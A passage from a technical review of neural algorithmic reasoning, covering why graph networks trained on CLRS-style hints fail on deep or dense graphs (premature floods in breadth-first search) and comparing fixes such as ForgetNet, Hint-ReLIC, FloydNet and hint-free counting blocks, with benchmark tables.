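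The network updates each node's hidden vector with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which learns how much of the old vector to keep. Each node's inputs are a mark showing whether it is the source, its reached bit and its number of neighbours divided by 8. The network also receives the maximum of the neighbours' encoded reached bits, so it can carry out the exact rule in one step. Once the network marks a node as reached, the node stays marked. Its predecessor is the lowest-numbered neighbour that the network marked one step earlier, so marking a node at the wrong step can produce a wrong predecessor.

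The main test used chains of cliques, which are groups of 16 nodes with an edge between every pair. Two random edges join each clique to the next. The longest chains have 64 cliques, or 1,024 nodes, and the search takes 77 steps on average. A second test used mazes in which a node has two neighbours on average and the search takes up to about 400 steps.

All 23 trained networks were perfect on the larger mazes, but only 17 were perfect on the chains of 32 and 64 cliques. On the longest chains, the other six marked between 22% and 92% of the nodes too early, which Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi call a premature flood. None of the six ever marked a node too late. On one of the longest chains, a network made no errors for 15 steps, began marking nodes too early at step 16 and had marked all 1,024 by step 17.

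This is possible because the training graphs are shallow. The search finishes within five steps in about 99% of the 6,000 graphs and never takes more than eight. Only 156 of the 61,200 training nodes are more than five hops from the source. From the sixth step on, the correct hint is therefore almost always "reached" for every node, so a network that starts to mark nodes regardless of their neighbours is barely penalised. Also, only 0.4% of training nodes have 12 or more neighbours, whereas every node in the chains has at least 15.

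### How the researchers found the cause

To locate the fault, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi set the hidden vectors to zero every four steps, leaving the weights and the reached bits unchanged. This made five of the six failing networks exact. The sixth floods by step five, too early for the resets to help. The hidden vectors must therefore carry the fault from step to step, since a correct search needs only the reached bits.

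They then changed the neighbour count in the input without changing the graph. Setting the count to 8 at every node made all six networks exact. Higher values made the flooding start sooner. One network flooded after 48 steps with an input equivalent to 13 neighbours, after 16 steps with 15, after 4 with 20 and after 2 with 24. An input of about 15 also made all six networks flood on the mazes, where they were otherwise exact. Breadth-first search doesn't need the neighbour count, but the networks had learned to respond to it.

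A flood could happen because a hidden vector counts steps and triggers after a certain number, or because a high neighbour count pushes the vector a little closer to "reached" at every step. In a test of these two explanations, the networks received a typical neighbour count for the first k steps and the true count afterwards. With k = 32, a network that normally flooded at step 16 should flood at step 33 if it counts steps, and at step 48 if the neighbour count pushes it gradually. It flooded at step 40. By a criterion fixed in advance, none of the six networks counted steps, three matched the gradual push and three fell in between.

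By step 20, a node 50 hops from the source cannot have received any information from it. Yet the failing networks' score for "reached" still climbed at such nodes when the neighbour count was high. When the count was typical, the score climbed at most a fifth as much.

### Which fixes worked

The next table compares the fixes. A run counts as failed unless it was perfect on both sets of long chains. The last column gives the share of predecessors predicted correctly on random graphs with 800 nodes, which are only four hops deep but have 15 neighbours per node.

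| Change | Failed runs, of 23 | Nodes correct, random graphs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 58% |
| Neighbour count fixed at 8 in testing | 0 | 100% |
| No neighbour count in training or testing | 0 | 100% |
| 200 dense graphs added to training | 0 | 100% |
| 2,000 sparse grids added to training | 1 | 44% |
| Random starting vectors | 1 | 54% |
| Extra training rollouts from a random step | 5 | 62% |
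| Gradients blocked after every second step | 7 | 59% |
| Gradients blocked after every step | 0 | 77% |
| Hidden vectors reset at every step | 0 | 69% |

Only the three changes that removed the unusual neighbour count, or made it familiar, solved both tests. The extra training graphs had to be dense but did not need to be deep. Adding 2,000 chains of four cliques, which are no deeper than the original training graphs, also removed all the failures. Adding the sparse grids, which were up to 26 hops deep, made the results on dense random graphs worse. Familiar neighbour counts do not fully explain the improvement, because the dense training graphs also fixed the networks' failures on test graphs with about twice as many neighbours per node.

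Blocking the gradients stops the loss at one step from changing how earlier steps shape the hidden vector. No run failed with the gradients blocked, but the difference from six failures is not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.16). The three such networks that the researchers probed also flooded when the neighbour count was high enough. But with a simpler update in place of the GRU, all 23 runs failed whether or not the researchers blocked the gradients, and blocking also failed to protect the networks described earlier that sum over neighbours.

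### Floods in the benchmark's own networks

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also trained three networks from SALSA-CLRS with the benchmark's code and hints. These networks take the maximum over neighbours and do not receive a neighbour count as input, so the fault just described should not have affected them. Among the runs that learned the small graphs, flooding occurred on the longest chains in three of seven for the GIN network, one of ten for the pointer graph network and none of eight for the recurrent network RecGNN.

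These floods began at nearly the same step on dense chains and sparse mazes. One GIN network flooded at step 18 on both, and another at about step 39. This suggests some form of step counting, but the researchers did not examine these networks' hidden vectors. The GIN network that flooded at step 18 did the same on 199 of the 200 triangulated graphs tested from the benchmark, which have 1,600 nodes each. Most of the benchmark's other test graphs are too shallow for a search to last that long.

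Correct hints did not guarantee correct answers. These networks predict predecessors with a separate decoder. On the longest chains, the pointer graph network got only 34% of predecessors right on average, although nine of its ten runs had almost perfect timing. Always choosing the lowest-numbered neighbour would score 19%.

### Old information in the hidden vectors

The resets could repair a search because the reached bits alone determine its next step. A process in which the current state fully determines the next has the Markov property. *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Bohde, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that all the algorithms in CLRS-30 have this property, because each recorded hint contains the algorithm's entire state. In insertion sort, the current order and two position markers determine the next order and markers. A hidden vector from the previous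 step adds nothing that the algorithm needs, but it can contain patterns that hold only for small inputs. The hidden vector also let the insertion sort network studied by Mylonas and Spyropoulos sort lists without following its hints.

Their first network, ForgetNet, leaves out the old hidden vector. In the notation used earlier, the encoder changes as follows:

$$z_i^{(t)} = f\big(x_i^{(t)}, h_i^{(t-1)}\big) \quad\longrightarrow\quad z_i^{(t)} = f\big(x_i^{(t)}\big)$$

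In ForgetNet, only the predicted hint passes from one step to the next. ForgetNet beat an otherwise identical network on 23 of the 30 algorithms, but it was harder to train. Early in training the predicted hints are mostly wrong, so the second step starts from a wrong state and learns little from its target. Passing the hidden vector along as well gives the network a second path from the correct input to the later steps that bypasses the wrong hints.

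G-ForgetNet therefore keeps this path during early training and gradually closes it. A learned gate g, with values between 0 and 1, multiplies each entry of the old hidden vector, and the loss includes a penalty on the size of the gate:

$$z_i^{(t)} = \big[\,f(x_i^{(t)}),\ g_i^{(t)} \odot h_i^{(t-1)}\,\big], \qquad \text{loss}^{(t)} = \text{hint loss}^{(t)} + \lambda \sum_i \big\lVert g_i^{(t)} \big\rVert$$

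Bohde and colleagues measured how much of the old vector passed through the gate during training, and on most algorithms the amount fell to nearly zero. Without the penalty, the average score was 79.3% instead of 82.9%.

The table gives scores on inputs with 64 items, averaged over ten training runs. Floyd–Warshall finds the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes, and quickselect finds the item at a given rank in a list.

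| Algorithm | Ordinary network | ForgetNet | G-ForgetNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 30.3% | 97.1% | 74.3% |
| Insertion sort | 70.6% | 95.2% | 98.4% |
| Bubble sort | 61.9% | 75.1% | 83.2% |
| Naive string matching | 80.3% | 62.2% | 97.0% |
| Floyd–Warshall | 53.0% | 38.1% | 56.3% |
| Quickselect | 1.5% | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| Average of all 30 | 73% | 79% | 83% |

G-ForgetNet improved on the ordinary network for every algorithm, which supports the Markov argument. But it scored only 6.3% on quickselect, so old hidden vectors are not the main obstacle for every algorithm. The gate also hurt performance on depth-first search, where the network without any old vectors did much better.

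A network without the old vector can still be misled by its inputs within a single step. The network in the last row of the table of fixes is close to ForgetNet, and it never flooded on the long chains. On dense random graphs, it still got 31% of the predecessors wrong because its input included the neighbour count at every step. The argument for removing the old vector also depends on complete hints, since the network would have to store any part of the algorithm's state that a hint left out.

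### Input changes that should not matter

A step of an algorithm usually depends on a small part of the input. Bubble sort, which compares neighbouring numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order, starts on the list 5, 2, 8, 3 by swapping 5 and 2. Adding a 7 at the end does not affect this step, but inserting it between 5 and 2 does, because the algorithm then compares 5 with 7 and leaves them in place. A network that responds to a 7 added at the end has learned to use something the algorithm ignores at this step, and larger inputs contain many more such irrelevant items.

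Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, turned this observation into a training method called Hint-ReLIC. They divide the state at each step into a part that determines the next step and a remainder that can take any value. They then make a copy of each training input that differs only in the remainder. For depth-first search, which in CLRS-30 visits the lowest-numbered unvisited neighbour first, they can attach new nodes with high numbers to make the copy.

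The loss compares the vectors that the network forms for the two copies. Suppose node 4 should point to node 2. In both copies, the vector for the pointer from 4 to 2 should be similar, and it should differ from the vectors for all other pointers from node 4. With x and x′ for the two copies, f for the vector of a pointer and φ for a measure of similarity, the main term for the correct pointer i is:

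$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp \phi\big(f(x, i),\, f(x', i)\big)}{\sum_{j \neq i} \exp \phi\big(f(x, i),\, f(x', j)\big)}$$

A second term penalises differences between the network's predictions across altered copies. The two terms together replace the ordinary loss on the hints. Bevilacqua and colleagues also added a reversed version of every pointer hint, so that a node receives information about which nodes point to it. They tested the method on 17 CLRS algorithms, with three training runs each, using the network of Ibarz and colleagues as the baseline.

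| Algorithm, 64 items | Baseline with hints | With reversed pointers | Hint-ReLIC | Final answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 32.1% | 49.1% | 95.2% | 68.5% |
| Quicksort | 70.5% | 85.7% | 93.3% | 71.6% |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5% | 31.4% | 76.8% | 57.6% |
| Floyd–Warshall | 46.5% | 46.3% | 72.2% | 40.8% |
| Prim | 87.6% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Binary search | 74.6% | 50.4% | 89.7% | 93.2% |
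| Average of all 17 | 78.9% | 80.4% | 93.0% | 83.2% |

The reversed pointers account for little of the average gain. The altered copies had at most one more node than the largest training input, so the improvement did not come from training on much larger inputs. On average, the baseline with hints did worse than a network trained on final answers alone, while Hint-ReLIC did better than both. How training uses the hints can therefore matter more than whether it uses them.

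The method never runs the algorithm on the altered copies, but its designers need to understand the algorithm well enough to choose harmless changes. It also protects only against the kinds of change they include. For example, varying the number of neighbours in breadth-first search might prevent floods, but Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi did not test Hint-ReLIC.

### More nodes or more neighbours?

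In CLRS-30, the larger test graphs also have more neighbours per node. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) separates the two changes by using graphs in which every node has the same number of neighbours. One test doubled the number of nodes from 16 to 32 and kept four neighbours per node. A second kept 32 nodes and doubled the neighbours per node from four to eight. A third doubled both. Each network trained on 100,000 graphs.

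These networks learned only from final answers, so the experiment shows which changes to the graph are hard for message passing, but not whether step-level supervision would help. The table gives the share of test graphs for which the network's entire output was correct.

| Algorithm | More nodes | More neighbours | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Bellman-Ford | 87.5% | 83.0% | 84.9% |
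| Strongly connected components | 64.4% | 75.6% | 65.6% |
| Depth-first search | 3.7% | 81.6% | 0.1% |
| Prim | 53.2% | 4.5% | 6.7% |
| Kruskal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Floyd–Warshall | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of nine algorithms | 50.8% | 57.8% | 45.2% |

Networks fail at depth-first search mainly on graphs with more nodes, and at Prim's algorithm mainly on graphs with more neighbours per node. This is probably because depth-first search visits nodes one after another, so its path grows with the number of nodes, while in Prim's algorithm extra neighbours add competing edges with similar weights. For Kruskal's algorithm and Floyd–Warshall, graph accuracy is too low to show a difference, but node accuracy is 10 to 13 points lower with more neighbours than with more nodes.

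Adding neighbours doesn't seem to affect breadth-first search. This is consistent with the premature floods, because graphs with 32 nodes and eight neighbours per node are only a few hops deep, so the search ends before a late flood can develop.

A network can fail on graphs no larger than those it was trained on if the scale of its inputs changes. CLRS-30 gives each node a position between 0 and 1, evenly spaced by index, and algorithms such as depth-first search use these positions to decide which neighbour comes first. Mahdavi and colleagues took a network that was perfect on 16-node graphs and tested it on the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph. The positions now ran from 0 to 0.25 instead of 0 to 1, and the network failed. When they used randomly spaced positions for about half of the training graphs, the average score on seven algorithms that depend on order rose from 60.5% to 66.2%.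 The score on depth-first search rose from 25.4% but was still only 31.7%.

### What a test has to contain

A test can miss all these failures if its graphs are large in only one respect. The table gives results for the breadth-first search network before any fixes, averaged over the 23 training runs.

| Test graphs | Average depth | Average neighbours | Graphs fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 800 nodes | 5 | 9 | 98% |
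| Random, 800 nodes | 4 | 15 | 23% |
| Triangulated, 800 nodes | 17 | 7 | 100% |
| Mazes, 1,024 nodes | 403 | 2 | 100% |
| Chains of cliques, 1,024 nodes | 77 | 15 | 75% |

The mazes are by far the deepest graphs, and the network solved all of them. Dense random graphs show that it is sensitive to the number of neighbours, but they would not reveal the floods in the benchmark's own networks, because those begin at step 18 or later. None of the SALSA-CLRS test sets is both deep and dense. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi therefore recommend testing on deep graphs, some of them dense, and checking whether any input or sum over neighbours leaves the range common in training.

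Close values need to be tested separately from input size. Large random inputs contain close values, so a drop in accuracy on these inputs could come from either their size or the close values. Testing close values in an input of the training size isolates their effect, as the 16-node test with compressed positions does. A training-size graph with several edges of nearly equal weight would do the same for Prim's algorithm.

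The score should require the whole graph to be correct. In the mazes, a rule that always picks the lowest-numbered neighbour gets more than half of the predecessors right without any search, but it never gets a whole maze right. However, graph accuracy does not distinguish a network that fails at step 5 from one that fails at step 70. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi therefore also report the largest distance d from the source such that, at every distance up to d, the network marks at least 95% of the nodes at the right step.

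Even a deep, dense test can be too easy if all its graphs share a helpful regularity. One of Mahdavi and colleagues' networks scored over 98% in CLRS-30 at finding bridges, which are edges whose removal disconnects part of a graph. Nearly all the bridges in that test lie on chains that branch off a single connected core. The researchers then built 1,000 pairs of graphs, each with two dense communities. In one graph of each pair, a single edge joined the communities, making it a bridge. The other graph had a second edge between them, so the first was no longer a bridge. The network classified that first edge correctly in both graphs for only 7 of the 1,000 pairs, while random guessing would succeed for about 250.

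## Is supervision of the steps needed at all?

The case for hints is that many rules fit the final answers on small inputs, and training has to find one that also works on large inputs. The discrete networks of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, for example, became exact at breadth-first search when trained on its steps but never when trained only on its answers. However, the baseline network of Bevilacqua and colleagues did better on average without hints.

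Rodionov and Prokhorenkova argued against hints in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023), before they built the discrete network. Someone has to design the hints for each algorithm, and hints that suit one architecture may not suit another. The CLRS hints, for instance, assume a network that can compute each state from the previous one in a single round of message passing. Hints can also force a network to work sequentially when it could process many items in parallel.

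Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained networks on insertion sort with and without hints (supervision of the intermediate steps), then decoded the networks' pointers after every step on lists of 64 numbers. Without hints, almost all the pointers reached their final values in the first few steps. With hints, the pointers changed more gradually, as in the real algorithm, but the intermediate predictions were only loosely connected to the final answer. A network may therefore learn the hints as a separate task that contributes little to its output.

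### Hint-trained networks from 2022 to 2026

In 2022, the network of Ibarz and colleagues averaged 76.0% on CLRS-30 at 64 items. Later papers give higher averages for the same architecture. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) lists 80.0%, and *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.6% from its own runs. On depth-first search, *FloydNet* lists 100%, while Huang and colleagues obtained about 60%. A gain of a few points between papers can therefore come from differences in training rather than from a new method.

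G-ForgetNet, which gradually closes off the old hidden vector, averaged 82.9% in 2024. The method of Huang and colleagues reached 88.4% in 2026 by improving the encoder, the part of the network that turns each hint into a vector. In most earlier networks the encoder is a single linear layer for each kind of hint. The new encoder also passes messages between nodes, and extra decoders have to recover the current hints from its vectors:

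$$\text{loss}^{(t)} = \text{hint loss}^{(t)} + \lambda \cdot \text{reconstruction loss}^{(t)}$$

A second version hides some hint values and trains the network to fill them in from the others. In depth-first search, for example, a node with a discovery time but no finishing time must still be under exploration.

| Task group | Ibarz network | With reconstruction | With masked reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
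| Graphs | 86.7% | 93.8% | 94.7% |
| Sorting | 86.5% | 92.1% | 90.5% |
| Strings | 63.4% | 62.7% | 74.7% |
| Searching | 61.1% | 58.9% | 61.2% |
| All 30 tasks | 83.6% | 87.1% | 88.4% |

The last column somewhat overstates performance because it reports the best result from five different shares of hidden values. The score for strings also varied by 18.7 points between runs. With an ordinary linear encoder, the reconstruction loss improved results only slightly, so the improvement depends largely on the new architecture, though the network still trains on hints.

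### Better training on final answers

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova noticed that the usual comparison puts networks without hints at a disadvantage. A network with hints encodes its own predictions and feeds them into the next step, which amounts to an extra round of message passing. Networks without hints normally lack this part. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova kept it but gave it no targets, so the network could use it for any information it needed. They also removed the position of each item from the input unless the answer depended on it, as it does in depth-first search.

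For sorting, searching and minimum spanning trees, they added a loss that uses pairs of inputs. The lists 5, 2, 8, 3 and 40, 7, 90, 12 have the same relative order, so any algorithm that works by comparing numbers takes the same steps on both. The loss makes the network's vectors for the two lists similar at every step. For spanning trees, the paired inputs are graphs with the same edges and the same ranking of edge weights. Hint-ReLIC also compares altered inputs, but it uses the hints to determine what may change at each step. The new loss only requires the network to treat the two inputs alike, so it doesn't prescribe a particular algorithm.

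The network reached 98.7% on sorting, compared with 95.2% for the best earlier network. In Mohsenvand's comparison on 18 tasks, the changes to the architecture and inputs raised the average without hints from 80.5% to 86.0%, and the extra loss raised it to 87.9%. Hint-ReLIC averaged higher, at 93.0%, though on a slightly different set of 17 tasks. By 2023, training on answers alone could give the best results on individual tasks, but the best use of hints still gave better results overall.

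### FloydNet's state for every pair of items

Most graph networks store one vector for each node. FloydNet stores one for each ordered pair of nodes, or 4,096 vectors for a graph of 64 nodes. Pairs are a natural place to store distances, as the Floyd–Warshall algorithm does. It repeatedly checks whether a route from i to k becomes shorter by going through a middle node j:

$$D_{ik} \leftarrow \min\big(D_{ik},\ D_{ij} + D_{jk}\big)$$

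FloydNet replaces the minimum and the sum with learned operations. For every middle node, it combines the vectors of the pairs (i, j) and (j, k) into a key κ and a value ν. The vector of the pair (i, k) supplies a query q, and softmax attention averages the values:

$$a_{ijk} = \frac{\exp\big(q_{ik} \cdot \kappa_{ijk} / \sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_{p} \exp\big(q_{ik} \cdot \kappa_{ipk} / \sqrt{d}\big)}, \qquad o_{ik} = \sum_j a_{ijk}\, \nu_{ijk}$$

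Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. Each layer can join two routes that the previous layer found, so the longest route the network can assemble doubles with every layer.

The published average of 96.64% combines ten scores from runs with hints and twenty from runs without them. Without hints on any task, the average is 94.81%. The following table shows the tasks on which hints made the largest difference, including Graham scan, which finds the smallest convex polygon around a set of points.

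| Task, 64 items | With hints | Without hints |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 100% | 75.1% |
| Longest common subsequence | 95.7% | 86.1% |
| Optimal search tree | 82.9% | 74.5% |
| Matrix chain order | 91.5% | 85.2% |
| Maximum subarray | 86.2% | 80.6% |
| Graham scan | 88.8% | 99.6% |
| Segment intersection | 79.1% | 99.9% |
| Quickselect | 52.6% | 80.3% |
| Floyd–Warshall | 64.2% | 96.2% |
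| Binary search | 24.7% | 94.5% |

Four of the five tasks that gained most from hints use dynamic programming, which builds an answer from the answers to smaller subproblems. The version with hints ran out of memory on nine other tasks. It averages 87.9% on the remaining 21, compared with 93.1% for the version without hints.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of hints. Predicting them takes so much memory that the networks with hints had only 8 layers, while those without had 32 to 80. Yu and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that hints are harmful in themselves.

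They also tested networks trained on 16 nodes with random graphs of 160 nodes.

| Nodes correct, 160 nodes | With hints | Without hints |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100% | 100% |
| Dijkstra | 75.2% | 99.3% |
| Minimum spanning tree | 38.9% | 97.6% |
| Depth-first search | 26.4% | 60.6% |

Hints helped performance on depth-first search at 64 nodes but hurt it badly at 160, although the two tests use different kinds of random graph. The same comparison includes three older graph networks, which did worse with hints in 10 of 12 cases. For example, RecGNN scored 76.0% on Dijkstra's algorithm without hints and 25.0% with them. FloydNet's difference in depth therefore probably doesn't fully explain why it did worse with hints.

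The amount of training data also had a large effect. FloydNet averaged 90.1% when trained on a fixed set of examples and 96.6% when trained on a continuous supply of new ones. On the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which searches for a pattern in text, accuracy rose from 27% to 99%.

### Attention at zero temperature

Mohsenvand identifies three causes of failure on larger inputs. Attention disperses over more items, as the dispersion lemma predicts. Learned scores have limited resolution, so they can rank close competitors in the wrong order. The third cause is carried error, which affects networks that apply one layer repeatedly and pass a continuous state from each iteration to the next.

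A network trained on depth-first search showed carried error. At the depths covered in training, it scored a node's true parent about 15 higher than any other candidate. Deeper in the search tree, this lead fell to between −0.6 and 4.4, and where it was negative, the network chose the wrong parent.

Mohsenvand designed a layer to remove all three causes. Like FloydNet, it keeps a state for every pair of items and updates it through every possible middle item. It differs in how it reads those middle items. Softmax attention divides by the sum Z of the exponentiated scores, and as the temperature T approaches zero, this sum depends on only two quantities:

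$$Z_T = \sum_k e^{s_k/T}, \qquad T \log Z_T \to s^{*}, \qquad Z_T\, e^{-s^{*}/T} \to g^{*}$$

Here s* is the best score and g* is the number of items with that score. For the scores 3, 3 and 1, s* is 3 and g* is 2. Adding any number of items with lower scores changes neither.

When all the eligible items have the same score, only the tie count matters, and it becomes a simple count. The layer applies one learned yes-or-no test A to the pair (i, k) and another, B, to the pair (k, j), then counts the middle items that pass both:

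$$N(i, j) = \sum_k A(i, k)\, B(k, j)$$

Suppose both tests check for an edge. In the five-node graph used earlier, N(A, D) is 2, because B and C are both neighbours of A and D, while N(A, E) is 0. The layer computes many such counts with different tests and compares them in pairs. It passes on only two bits for each comparison, which record whether one count is larger and whether they are equal. Counts can grow with the input, but these bits are always 0 or 1, as in training.

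In the strictest version, which Mohsenvand calls the cold block, numbers such as list items and edge weights never enter the network's vectors. The block compares them exactly and passes on only the results. Replacing the numbers with others in the same relative order therefore cannot change the answer, and in tests it changed none of 5.3 million answers across 41 trained models. The extra loss used by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova encourages this property but does not guarantee it.

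At the start of each loop, the cold block discards its vectors and rebuilds them from the original input and the bits found so far. This prevents small errors from accumulating, much as discrete states do, but here no training target specifies what the bits should mean.

The network trains only on final answers. A yes-or-no test has no useful gradient, so training computes the output from the exact 0 or 1 but updates the weights using the slope of a smooth curve. This is called straight-through estimation.

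Mohsenvand also built a less strict version, the general block. Half of its channels count and compare, while the other half pass on the strength of the best middle item as a real number. The block represents the input's numbers as vectors and carries its state from loop to loop, so it only partly removes the three causes.

### Max retrieval with 16,384 items

For max retrieval, Mohsenvand's network counts, for each item, how many others have a higher priority, and outputs the class of the item with a count of zero. If the priorities are 5, 2, 8 and 3, the counts are 1, 3, 0 and 2. The same rule works for a set of any size.

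After training on sets of 5 to 16 items, the network was correct on at least 99.95% of test sets at every size up to 16,384 items, in all ten training runs. It erred only on sets whose two highest priorities were equal at the computer's precision. The sparse attention of Vasylenko and colleagues had scored 62.7% at 4,096 items.

A second network gave the most informative result. It used the same inputs but, instead of counting each rival as 0 or 1, added up soft values between 0 and 1. Its accuracy fell to 42% at 4,096 items. When Mohsenvand replaced the soft values with hard decisions, without changing any weights, accuracy rose to at least 99.96% at every size and in every run. The network had learned which rivals to count, but the soft sum lost this information on large sets.

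Small errors in the individual values explain the loss. The average value the network assigned to a rival varied between classes by 0.0012 to 0.0027. Across the 15 rivals in a set of 16, this shifts the total by at most 0.04, which is negligible because the totals of the best and second-best items differ by 1. Across 4,095 rivals, it shifts the total by 5 to 11, so an item from a favoured class can easily get a higher total than the true maximum.

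Hard reading did not fix the ordinary softmax networks described earlier, because their scores ranked close priorities wrongly. Both counting networks avoid this problem because their input includes the exact comparison of two priorities. They had to learn to use this comparison and ignore the item's class, but they did not have to learn to compare the numbers. The experiment therefore shows the value of built-in comparisons as well as of hard reading.

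### Thirty algorithms from answers alone

Mohsenvand then trained the blocks on all of CLRS-30 without hints. The averages below are for 64 items.

| Network | Hints | Average |
|---|---|---|
| FloydNet, published scores | On 10 tasks | 96.64% |
| FloydNet | None | 94.81% |
| General block, one per task | None | 97.04% |
| General block, one for all tasks | None | 97.20% |
| Cold block on 12 tasks, general block on 18 | None | 97.98% |

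The lead over FloydNet's published average is small, but the network is much smaller. One general block has about 147,000 parameters, while a 32-layer FloydNet has 73 million. The last row is less certain than the others because Mohsenvand changed the settings for several tasks after seeing the first results. With the settings chosen in advance, the combination in that row averaged 94.77%.

Hints had improved FloydNet by more than a point on six tasks. On five of these, the general block scored higher than FloydNet with hints or within 0.2 points of it. On matrix chain order, it scored 99.8%, compared with 91.5% for FloydNet with hints. The exception was depth-first search, on which the general block scored only 73.0%, but a cold block solved every graph of 64, 96 and 128 nodes in all three training runs. Changing the architecture therefore achieved what hints had achieved for FloydNet at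 64 nodes.

Another comparison shows how much accuracy depends on storing a state for every pair of items. When Mohsenvand stored one state per item and kept the same hard reading, average accuracy fell from 98.4% to 76.8%. Neither version used hints, but the 98.4% comes from a set of blocks that also includes built-in addition on six weighted-graph tasks. Accuracy barely changed on 12 tasks, including sorting and single-source shortest paths, but fell from 97.4% to 61.3% on the other 18.

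Good scores on CLRS-30 do not show how the blocks behave on deep graphs, because the longest routes in its Bellman–Ford tests have only four to seven edges. On a map of 250 towns with a route of 63 roads, three general blocks found the correct predecessor for 58, 27 and 137 towns. Three cold blocks found it for all 250, but a fixed rule rather than a learned one added up their route lengths.

General-purpose language models can now solve many of these tasks without special training. Mohsenvand tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 64 questions from eight CLRS tasks, each with 64 items, and it got 63 exactly right. On graph tasks it wrote between 3,759 and 23,575 tokens per answer, while the small block took 90 milliseconds on a laptop.

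### Exact rules from yes-or-no answers

The cold block can also learn from a single bit per example. In 2-SAT, the network has to decide whether a list of two-variable conditions, such as "x is true or y is false", can all hold at once. Mohsenvand trained three networks on problems with up to 16 variables. On problems with 500 variables, two made no errors and the third made one.

This success depended on the number of loops the network could use in training. With a tight limit, it learned to join chains of conditions so that their length doubled at each loop. An earlier network, with more loops than it needed and a higher learning rate, learned to detect contradictions only up to about 24 to 31 steps long, and its accuracy at 500 variables was 55%. In further runs, lowering the learning rate alone did not solve the problem. Both the doubling method and the length-limited one fit the small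 training problems, and the yes-or-no answers did not favour the one that generalises.

Some of the cold blocks have been proved correct for lists of any length. In one experiment, the blocks had to use a list of statements about parents and children to decide whether one person was another's ancestor. A language model read the statements, and the block was trained to chain them using yes-or-no answers about lists of up to 16 statements. Of 28 training runs on this and a similar task, 23 succeeded. Each update in these blocks depends on a finite table, so Mohsenvand could prove all 23 correct by checking every case. The proof assumes that the language model reads the statements correctly and that nobody is their own ancestor. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova had obtained a similar guarantee for their discrete network, but only after training it on the steps.

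### Which causes of failure can step-level supervision remove?

Step-level supervision does not prevent dispersion, because on small inputs a network can meet the supervision targets by scoring the right choice only moderately higher than the others. In the soft-count experiment, the network had already learned the right choice, so further supervision of that choice would have corrected little. Only changing how the scores were read restored its accuracy.

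Hints also do little to fix poor resolution. Max retrieval has just one step, and the errors come from pairs of priorities that are closer together than almost any in training. A target marking the correct item in each small set would leave these errors almost unchanged. Training on sets that contain very close values could reduce them, and an exact comparison inside the network can too.

Hints can address carried error more directly than the other causes, because they define a complete state from which the network can restart at every step. ForgetNet restarts this way by passing on only its predicted hints. But supervision alone does not remove the old information, as the premature floods in breadth-first search showed. The cold block shows that a network can restart from a clean state without hints, provided it forms suitable bits of its own.

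Hints also help networks find the right rule, a problem outside Mohsenvand's three causes. The failed 2-SAT network and the discrete networks trained without hints both learned rules that worked only up to a certain distance. FloydNet's largest gains from hints were on depth-first search and dynamic programming, where answers on small inputs may reveal little about how to build up the solution. Supervision can steer training towards a rule, but the network's ability to keep applying it accurately as inputs grow depends on the architecture.

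### Costs and remaining errors

Both FloydNet and Mohsenvand's blocks consider every middle item for every pair, so the computation in each layer or loop grows with the cube of the number of items. A graph of 1,600 nodes needs a million times as much computation per loop as a graph of 16. Depth-first search also needs about as many loops as there are nodes, so its total computation grows with the fourth power of the number of nodes. Mohsenvand shows that this number of loops cannot be reduced to a power of the logarithm of the graph's size unless a widely held assumption about parallel computing is false. The graph networks in SALSA-CLRS are less accurate, but they can run on 1,600 nodes because they pass messages only along edges.

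Some errors come from gaps in the training data. The cold block scored 90.0% at finding strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes in a directed graph that can all reach one another. Many of its errors came from confusing the nodes through which edges enter a group, and small training graphs rarely contain groups with several such nodes. Mohsenvand searched for small graphs on which three trained networks disagreed and added these graphs to the training data, which raised the score to 97.1% without hints. A set of graphs designed by hand raised it to 98.2%, also without hints.

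The cold block's design limits it on string matching, which requires a running count of matching characters, because the block can pass on only comparisons between counts. When Mohsenvand supplied the count through a fixed program, all six runs were exact. The general block, which can carry real numbers, scored about 99% without this help. The cold block also stayed near chance at deciding whether two line segments intersect, even when given the product of coordinates the task requires, while the general block scored 99.3%.

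The optimal search tree is the clearest case in which training on answers fails to find the rule. The task is to arrange keys in a tree so that the average search is as short as possible, and the general block scores 82.7%. The textbook solution applies a two-line formula to larger and larger ranges of keys. Mohsenvand wrote a small language for such formulas and had a computer test all 219,672 programs in it against 200 training inputs. The six programs that fitted were all versions of the textbook formula, and they were correct on all 66,560 test pairs. Within that language, 200 small examples were enough to single out the right formula, which gradient descent failed to find. However, Mohsenvand already knew the solution when writing the language, so the result does not show that a computer could have discovered the formula unaided. FloydNet also struggled with this task, but hints raised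 its score from 74.5% to 82.9%.

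## Does guiding attention help transformers on longer sequences?

The masked transformer that sorted lists of 100 numbers worked best without any information about positions, but many tasks on strings depend on order. To add two numbers, a transformer has to find the digits with the same place value, and to match brackets it has to identify which came first. Longer strings make such tasks harder because attention is divided among more symbols, and many of those symbols are at positions that never occurred in training.

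A transformer with learned absolute position encoding learns a separate vector for each position. If no training string has more than 16 symbols, the vector for position 17 keeps its random starting values. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) instead rotates the vectors that produce the attention scores, so position affects a score only through the distance between two symbols.

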